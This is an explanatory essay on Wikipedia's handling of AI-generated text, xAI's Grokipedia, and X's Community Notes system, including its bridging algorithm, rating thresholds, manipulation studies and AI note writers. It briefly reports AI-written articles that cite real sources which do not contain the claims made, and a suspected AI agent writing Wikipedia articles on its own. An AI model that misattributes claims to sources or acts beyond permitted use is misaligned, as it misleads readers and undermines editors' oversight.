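The replies to Lanier are right that Wikipedia's editors argue as individuals and that the best articles depend on a few of them. But Lanier was right about how people use the site, because very few readers open a talk page, and a polished paragraph doesn't show whether twenty people argued over it or one person wrote it unopposed. His fear that anonymous insiders could quietly control the content also came true on the Croatian-language Wikipedia.

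### Text written by AI

Language models let anyone write in the authoritative style that worried Lanier. For *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff at Wiki Education, a charity that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram's AI detector and spent a month checking the 178 that it flagged. Only 7 per cent of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. But more than two-thirds contained claims that were missing from the real, relevant sources they cited, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

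This is harder to detect than an invented reference, which an editor can discover by searching for the title, because checking a claim against a real book means finding the book and reading it. The claim may be true, but the citation gives no reason to believe it. In September 2026, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Sage Ross, the charity's chief technology officer, still described matching a specific claim to a specific source as the point where AI usually fails, although he accepted that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest suitable sources.

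Ross also explained that editors had always judged newcomers partly by their writing. Coherent prose in an encyclopedic tone suggested that the writer had made an effort and knew the subject, but AI has made that signal nearly useless. Promoting a company in neutral-sounding language used to take some skill and now takes very little. In terms of the earlier formula, people can add errors more often, and each one takes longer to find.

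Wikipedia's editors have adopted increasingly strict rules on AI-generated content. First they let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). In February 2026, almost two-thirds of those voting on the German Wikipedia backed a broad ban. In March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles on its own. Later that month, on 20 March, the English edition adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and the overwhelming majority supported the rule (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

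Editors may still use AI to suggest small improvements to their own prose and to translate articles from other language editions. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that the English Wikipedia's rule warns against rejecting text for its style alone, because some people write like language models. Editors are supposed to check whether the text meets the content rules, so in practice enforcing the ban requires checking sources.

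Checking and advice seem to reduce the problem. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of student work flagged in its programme peaked in spring 2025, before the charity began warning participants, and then fell to just above 10 per cent. The charity says it cannot tell how much AI text Pangram misses, so some of the fall could be due to students disguising it better.

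Editors cannot keep AI text out of the sources they cite. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that consist largely of AI-generated material. LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. A false claim from such a site can still pass the verifiability test, because the source does contain it.

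AI can also help editors correct articles. Semnani and colleagues gave eight experienced editors a browser tool that highlighted possible contradictions and linked to the evidence. The editors found 64.7 per cent more contradictions per hour with the tool than without it, even though they could use search engines and chatbots when they didn't have it. They made the final decision in each case, so the tool is compatible with a rule that people must write the articles.

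### An encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of them with Wikipedia's and found that 56 per cent carried a notice saying they were adapted from it. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Much of Grokipedia therefore comes from the work of Wikipedia's editors, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation that a claim is correct.

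Grokipedia's articles were usually longer and cited about twice as many sources, but the sources were worse. The first three rows below use Wikipedia editors' list of frequently discussed sources, and the last uses ratings by outside researchers.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
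| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with high outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia's list is not a neutral standard for scoring its rival Grokipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation. But the outside ratings support the same conclusion. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

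The next version of Grokipedia had much shorter articles. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four AI models to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 per cent of Wikipedia's as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to the economic right, and Wikipedia's to social liberals. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings.

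The judges' standards differed so much that the percentages mean little by themselves. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9 per cent of the articles neutral, while Anthropic's Claude rated only 25 per cent neutral. The ranking is more trustworthy, since it was the same for every judge, and most ratings stayed the same when Vlahos and colleagues removed a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. The judges could still share a bias, because language models learn from much of the same text, including Wikipedia. Neither comparison measured how many of the statements were true. Measuring this would require a blind expert review like Nature's, with whole articles and a check on the reviewers. Grok's newer versions might well do better in such a review than the early ones.

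## Crowd fact-checking and Community Notes

Crowd fact-checking relies on ratings, whereas Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by comparing sources. In its simplest form, ordinary people rate how accurate a news story seems, and a website averages their ratings. In X's more elaborate Community Notes system, users write short corrections to misleading posts, and other users' ratings determine which corrections the public sees.

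### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple version of crowd fact-checking on 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The lay raters, 1,128 Americans recruited online, each read only the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half of them also saw which website had published each one. Using articles from Facebook made the test realistic, because the crowd would have looked far more skilful if the researchers had mixed obvious truths with absurd claims.

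The professionals often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", only 49.3 per cent of the time. Their more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, and 0.56 on political articles. The average rating of eight laypeople, who were balanced between the parties and knew each article's publisher, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average. This was not significantly lower than the professionals' 0.62 correlation with each other. With 22 laypeople, the correlation rose to 0.66, which was significantly higher.

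That comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, because an average of three professionals' ratings contains less random error than one professional's ratings, so the crowd's ratings correlate more strongly with it. If a fourth professional agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the three. So the crowd probably came close to a single professional without beating one, which is still impressive for people who read a few lines and did no research.

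The crowd did worse on articles that divided the professional fact-checkers. Given one true article and one false one, a crowd of 26 who knew the publishers rated the true one higher 86 per cent of the time. For crowds of that size, the figure was 90 to 92 per cent on articles where the professionals were unanimous and 74 to 78 per cent on the rest. A website can't tell in advance whether professionals would agree about an article.

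Other experiments have found larger gaps between crowds and experts. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) describes work by Tim Draws and co-workers in which lay raters were more likely than experts to accept misleading claims as true, and how they differed from experts depended on their political orientation. Adding more raters would not correct a general tendency to believe claims, because the raters share it. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that lay judgements often agreed with experts', but that their quality depended on when the judgements were made and how experienced the raters were.

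Allen and colleagues found that people agreed more with professional fact-checkers if they knew more about politics, reasoned more reflectively or preferred the Democratic Party. A site could use such traits to choose better raters, but selecting them by party preference would remove the political balance that is supposed to protect the site from accusations of bias.

### How a note reaches the public

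Twitter, as X was then called, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Its contributors choose which posts to check and which notes to rate, whereas Allen and colleagues assigned articles to people at random. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describe the process:

1. New contributors can only rate other people's notes. After helping five notes reach a verdict, they may write their own.
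2. A contributor writes a note explaining why a post is misleading, usually with links to sources. At this stage only other contributors can see it.
3. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
4. About once an hour, software recalculates the notes' scores from all the ratings.
5. If a note's score reaches 0.40 and the note passes several other checks, X holds it for a short time and then shows it to everyone below the post.
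6. The verdict can change for two weeks, after which X normally locks it.

Other companies have copied the idea. According to *Trust the crowd* (2026), YouTube began a pilot in June 2024, and in January 2025 Meta announced that Community Notes would replace its professional fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta made the change only in the United States at first, and uses X's published algorithm. TikTok followed in April 2025 with a version called Footnotes.

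### The bridging algorithm

Counting votes would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, a ranking method that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. It models each rating as a sum:

*rating* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is the general tendency of all contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how much more generous this particular rater is than average.
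- *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have been taken out. This is the score that must reach 0.40.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates each contributor's viewpoint from their ratings, without any information about their politics. It finds the values that best predict all the ratings, so people who like and dislike the same notes get similar viewpoint values. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that X uses a single number for viewpoint because one number captures the main disagreement among contributors, which is usually political.

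An invented example shows why bridging differs from voting. Ten raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and ninety have a viewpoint of +0.5. For every rater, μ + *i*ᵤ = 0.2.

| Note | Helpful, of the 10 | Helpful, of the 90 | Overall approval | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 72 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Note B would win an ordinary vote, but the model attributes all the disagreement about it to viewpoint. It predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller. B's helpfulness score is only 0.3, which is too low, and B also fails a second test, which requires *f*ₙ to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. X would publish Note A, which has equal support from both groups and a score of 0.6. Adding another thousand raters to the larger group would not get B published if they rated it the same way.

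The real calculation also includes penalties that pull the terms towards zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so if a note's support could be due to either its quality or its politics, the model tends to attribute it to politics until there is more evidence.

X runs several variants of this model for newer regions, less common languages and particular topics. In late 2025 it added another that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

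### Notes that run out of ratings

The penalty on helpfulness makes it hard for a note with few ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte expresses the effect as

*i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting μ, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The result is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings whose remainder is zero. With *r* at 0.6, a note scores 0.32 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 after eighteen. Notes that people like a little less need far more ratings:

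| *r* | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |

This prevents a few enthusiastic raters from publishing a note, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few contributors see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other test in the main model. About a third of them would have reached 0.40 if new ratings had resembled those they already had. But among such notes at least 180 days old, 44.3 per cent received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 68.8 per cent none after the third.

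### Accuracy

The notes that do appear seem to be very accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. In 2024 Matthew Allen and co-workers had medical professionals check 205 notes on the subject. Laprevotte reports that they judged 98 per cent of the notes accurate, while *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) gives the figure as 97 per cent. Vaccines are a favourable subject, however, because health agencies and medical journals have already answered most of the common claims, whereas people writing notes about a bombing an hour earlier have no such sources to use.

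Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva found no evidence that Community Notes used more persuasion techniques, such as loaded language, than professional fact-checks on average. They used software to look for these techniques in about two million notes and two collections of fact-checks. Raters tended to give lower marks to notes that appealed to patriotism or tried to discredit people by association, but higher marks to notes that oversimplified causes or consequences.

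### Why cross-partisan approval is not the same as truth

Bridging can remove errors that follow the political divide, but not errors that both sides make. If most people on both the left and the right wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a note saying so could get 80 per cent approval from each group, as note A did, and score 0.6.

A correct note can also fail because one side dislikes it. Suppose a note debunks a false claim popular with one party, and 95 per cent of one group but only 15 per cent of the other rate it helpful. With the viewpoints and baseline from the earlier example, its helpfulness score is 0.35 and its viewpoint score is 0.8, so it fails both tests. The note's sources might be excellent, but they affect its scores only if they change people's ratings.

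This second kind of failure appears to be common. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement to appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, who argue that Community Notes moderates polarising content too little by design. They also cite research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to rate notes on claims that took more effort to research.

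Agreement across parties has a practical advantage, because readers may be more willing to listen to a correction that their own side has approved. Research that Laprevotte reviews found that people trusted notes more than misinformation warnings without context, largely because notes explain what is wrong with the post. Cross-party approval is therefore a sensible test of whether a note will be well received, but checking its accuracy still requires comparing it with evidence.

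### Effects on sharing and deletion

*Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones. According to Laprevotte, several studies found that Community Notes reduced reshares of misleading posts on X by between 45 and 62 per cent. One of them, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

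The timing of notes makes these figures less impressive. Notes have historically appeared after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has happened, so a note that halves the remaining sharing prevents only about a tenth of the total. This may be why a study of the programme's gradual introduction, which Laprevotte also cites, found only a limited reduction in overall engagement with misinformation.

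Notes also lead some authors to retract their posts. Yang Gao, Maggie Mengqing Zhang and Huaxia Rui compared posts whose notes had just reached the publication threshold with posts whose notes had just missed it. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (2026) reports that authors were significantly more likely to retract a post when the note became public. Notes just above and just below the threshold are otherwise very similar, so publication itself probably causes the difference. Gao thinks authors respond to the damage to their reputation.

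### Delay, coverage and the supply of volunteers

Most proposed notes never appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that X published 8.3 per cent of the notes that contributors submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Only 13.55 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note received a helpful one. The share of notes published has since been slightly higher, at 10.7 per cent (91,670 of 857,256) of those that Laprevotte examined from November 2025 to August 2026.

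Professional fact-checkers are no faster than Community Notes. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check by an institution appeared four days after the false story surfaced, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Posts typically get most of their attention within a few hours, so both methods are slow by comparison.

Meta's system publishes an even smaller share of its notes. Truong and colleagues report that by mid-2025 about 70,000 contributors had written some 15,000 notes, of which about 6 per cent had appeared. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concluded that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries, according to Laprevotte. Meta does not release its data, so outside researchers cannot examine its notes as they do X's.

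Community Notes also has trouble keeping its writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40 per cent of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still contributing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024. The system depends heavily on the most active 1 per cent of writers, who have written 36 per cent of all helpful notes since 2024.

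It is unclear whether people stop contributing because nobody sees their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared first-time authors whose notes had narrowly succeeded or failed. Those who succeeded were an estimated 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, but the margin of error ran from −3.3 to +23.5 points. When a fault briefly hid all notes in May 2025, the number of contributors dropped to 57 per cent of its usual level, so many people carried on regardless.

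Coverage varies greatly by language. Stewart and colleagues classified 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025 and found that five languages accounted for more than 90 per cent of them. Contributors wrote fewer than 700 notes in the languages of India, although Indians are among the most active users of X. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no published notes. X has special models for smaller communities, but these still need raters to find agreement.

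X has tried to direct its volunteers by letting ordinary users request notes. Experienced writers see an alert once a post has enough requests. The threshold was five in May 2025, when Chuai, Zhang and colleagues collected their data for *Request a Note* (2026). Users had submitted almost 5.9 million requests, but only 6.3 per cent of requested posts reached the threshold. Among 98,685 English-language posts that did, 53.6 per cent received notes, and the researchers estimate that requests prompted only about 12 per cent of those. Requested posts by Republicans were more likely to receive notes than those by Democrats. This alone doesn't show whether the contributors were biased or the Republicans' posts contained more errors.

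### Manipulation

Coordinated groups might try to block good notes or publish bad ones. Truong and colleagues studied the blocking of good notes by running X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew exactly how helpful each note was. When every rater rated every note honestly, the algorithm missed 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it typically missed about 40 per cent or more, even with honest raters.

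Dishonest raters made this much worse. If about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down any note they thought helpful, no truly helpful notes appeared. Groups that targeted only one side's notes could block nearly all of them while barely affecting the rest. This took between 5 and 20 per cent of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were.

These figures show how the algorithm behaves under particular assumptions, not how often anyone manipulates X. About 605,000 people write or rate notes in a typical month, so 12 per cent would be more than 70,000 accounts. A far smaller group might be enough in a language with few contributors. The simulation also counts notes that fall just short of the threshold as unhelpful. Without dishonest raters, the published notes were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than those that should have appeared.

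Selvam and colleagues at Stanford University and X studied the opposite danger, in which a group fakes agreement between opponents. Using X's data from January 2025, they looked at notes with at least ten ratings and scores below the median. They estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of these notes over the threshold. They also found that, in unusual cases, a rating can move a note's score in the opposite direction to what the rater intended.

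This estimate covers only the central formula. X also looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, checks whether a note's score depends on a few extremely active raters, and requires a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side. A false note that reached the public would also attract new ratings, which might remove it.

The researchers disclose that four of the seven work on Community Notes at xAI, the company behind X, and that the lead researcher was an intern there. Their admission of a weakness is credible because it does not make the product look good, but their confidence in the remedy needs more outside scrutiny. X now asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes and calculates a second score from their answers. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. The principle is sound because a coordinated group has difficulty getting its own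 members into a random sample, and Allen and colleagues recommended something similar in 2021. However, extra checks can delay good notes in a system that is already slow.

### How far notes depend on professionals

Contributors rarely cite professional fact-checkers directly. Stewart and colleagues searched for links to 185 organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network and found them in only 3.2 per cent of notes. X published 12.7 per cent of the notes with these links and 8.1 per cent of the others, so about one in twenty published notes contained such a link. The difference in publication rates may be partly due to subject matter, because professionals tend to check claims that have a clear answer.

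The proportion of notes that cited a professional fact-checker varied by language, at 11.2 per cent in Italian and 1.4 per cent in Arabic. Japanese notes with such a link were more than twice as likely to appear as Japanese notes in general, but Italian notes with one were slightly less likely to appear than Italian notes in general.

Counting these links understates how much the notes rely on professional work. Many cite newspapers, official documents or Wikipedia, whose editors depend on published journalism. A volunteer can summarise a reporter's interview with an eyewitness, but could rarely have obtained the interview. Raters seem to care about the quality of the sources cited, since *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that notes citing unbiased sources received better ratings.

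Meta's decision could therefore weaken the sources that its volunteers use. In 2024 Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations. Stewart and colleagues report that 30 per cent of these organisations expected to publish less because of the change, and 8 per cent thought they might close. For each of 24 languages, only one certified organisation publishes mainly in that language. If that organisation closed, local contributors would have to rely on foreign fact-checkers, as many already do. Among non-English notes that cited a professional fact-checker, 30.6 per cent linked to at least one that publishes mainly in another language.

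### AI note writers

Since mid-2025, X has let developers run AI systems that propose notes on posts users have flagged. X labels these notes as AI-written, and people still rate them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that, among notes from the months up to 5 May 2026, 14.1 per cent of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0 per cent of human-written ones. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues state that a handful of AI writers now supply most of the helpful notes, but give no figures.

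AI's higher success rate does not prove that it writes better notes, because people and AI systems often choose different posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compares human and AI notes on the same posts. Between November 2025 and January 2026, an AI writer that could search the web and X wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. The human notes were published more often, at 18.0 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent for the AI notes.

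Yet raters preferred the AI system's notes. The system's advantage was about 10 percentage points among politically neutral raters but very small among right-leaning raters. Raters also tended to describe its notes as more neutral and better sourced. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI system's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

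Timing probably explains much of the contradiction. The AI system had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so human notes often came first and collected more ratings, with a median of 51 compared with 22 for AI notes. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with *r* at 0.5 would score 0.43 after 51 ratings but 0.36 after 22. Two equally good notes could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one was posted later.

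In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its language model Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher on average than the first, so the suggestions helped. Corrections to a draft's main claim were among the most useful suggestions. Suggestions from people with extreme political views were associated with smaller improvements.

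Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status. This is partly because every revision has to collect ratings again, and only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Counting each version as a separate note probably also lowers the percentage. Collaborative notes still add some coverage, because 76.5 per cent of the posts that received one had no other proposed note.

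More AI writers will not solve a shortage of raters, and they could make it worse by spreading the same number of ratings over more notes. They could also make errors harder to catch. If several writers use the same language model, and raters use it to check the notes, agreement between writers and raters adds little independent evidence.

### A proposal for faster publication

In November 2026 Laprevotte proposed publishing notes by precedent instead of waiting for them to reach a fixed score. The rule compares a new note's ratings with those that earlier notes had when X approved them. A note appears if, compared with each of at least five of those earlier notes, it has at least as much support, no more opposition and at least as many raters on each political side, including raters with strong views. The rule rejects a note if a previously rejected one had equal or better ratings on every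 measure, or if one additional strongly negative rating would change the result.

Laprevotte tested the rule on the 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. The rule would have published 75.4 per cent of the notes that X published and another 35,945 that X did not. Using both methods would have raised the share of notes published from 10.7 to 14.9 per cent. When both methods published a note, the new rule published it earlier in 68.7 per cent of cases. The median gain was 0.9 hours, but the average was 9.3 hours because the rule helped most with notes that X had published very late.

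Laprevotte judged the quality of the additional notes using ratings from contributors whom X had asked to rate randomly selected notes. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for all the notes X published. These ratings measure approval, however, and nobody has checked whether the additional notes are as accurate as those X published.

The rule would also make it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. In Laprevotte's tests, the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress fell from 24.4 to 5.6 per cent, but the share that five accounts could get published rose from 4.0 to 17.7 per cent. This may be a poor exchange, because a missing note leaves readers no worse informed, while a false note can mislead them with the apparent backing of both political sides. Laprevotte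 suggests an additional safeguard that would narrow the gap, but it would somewhat slow publication and reduce the number of notes published.
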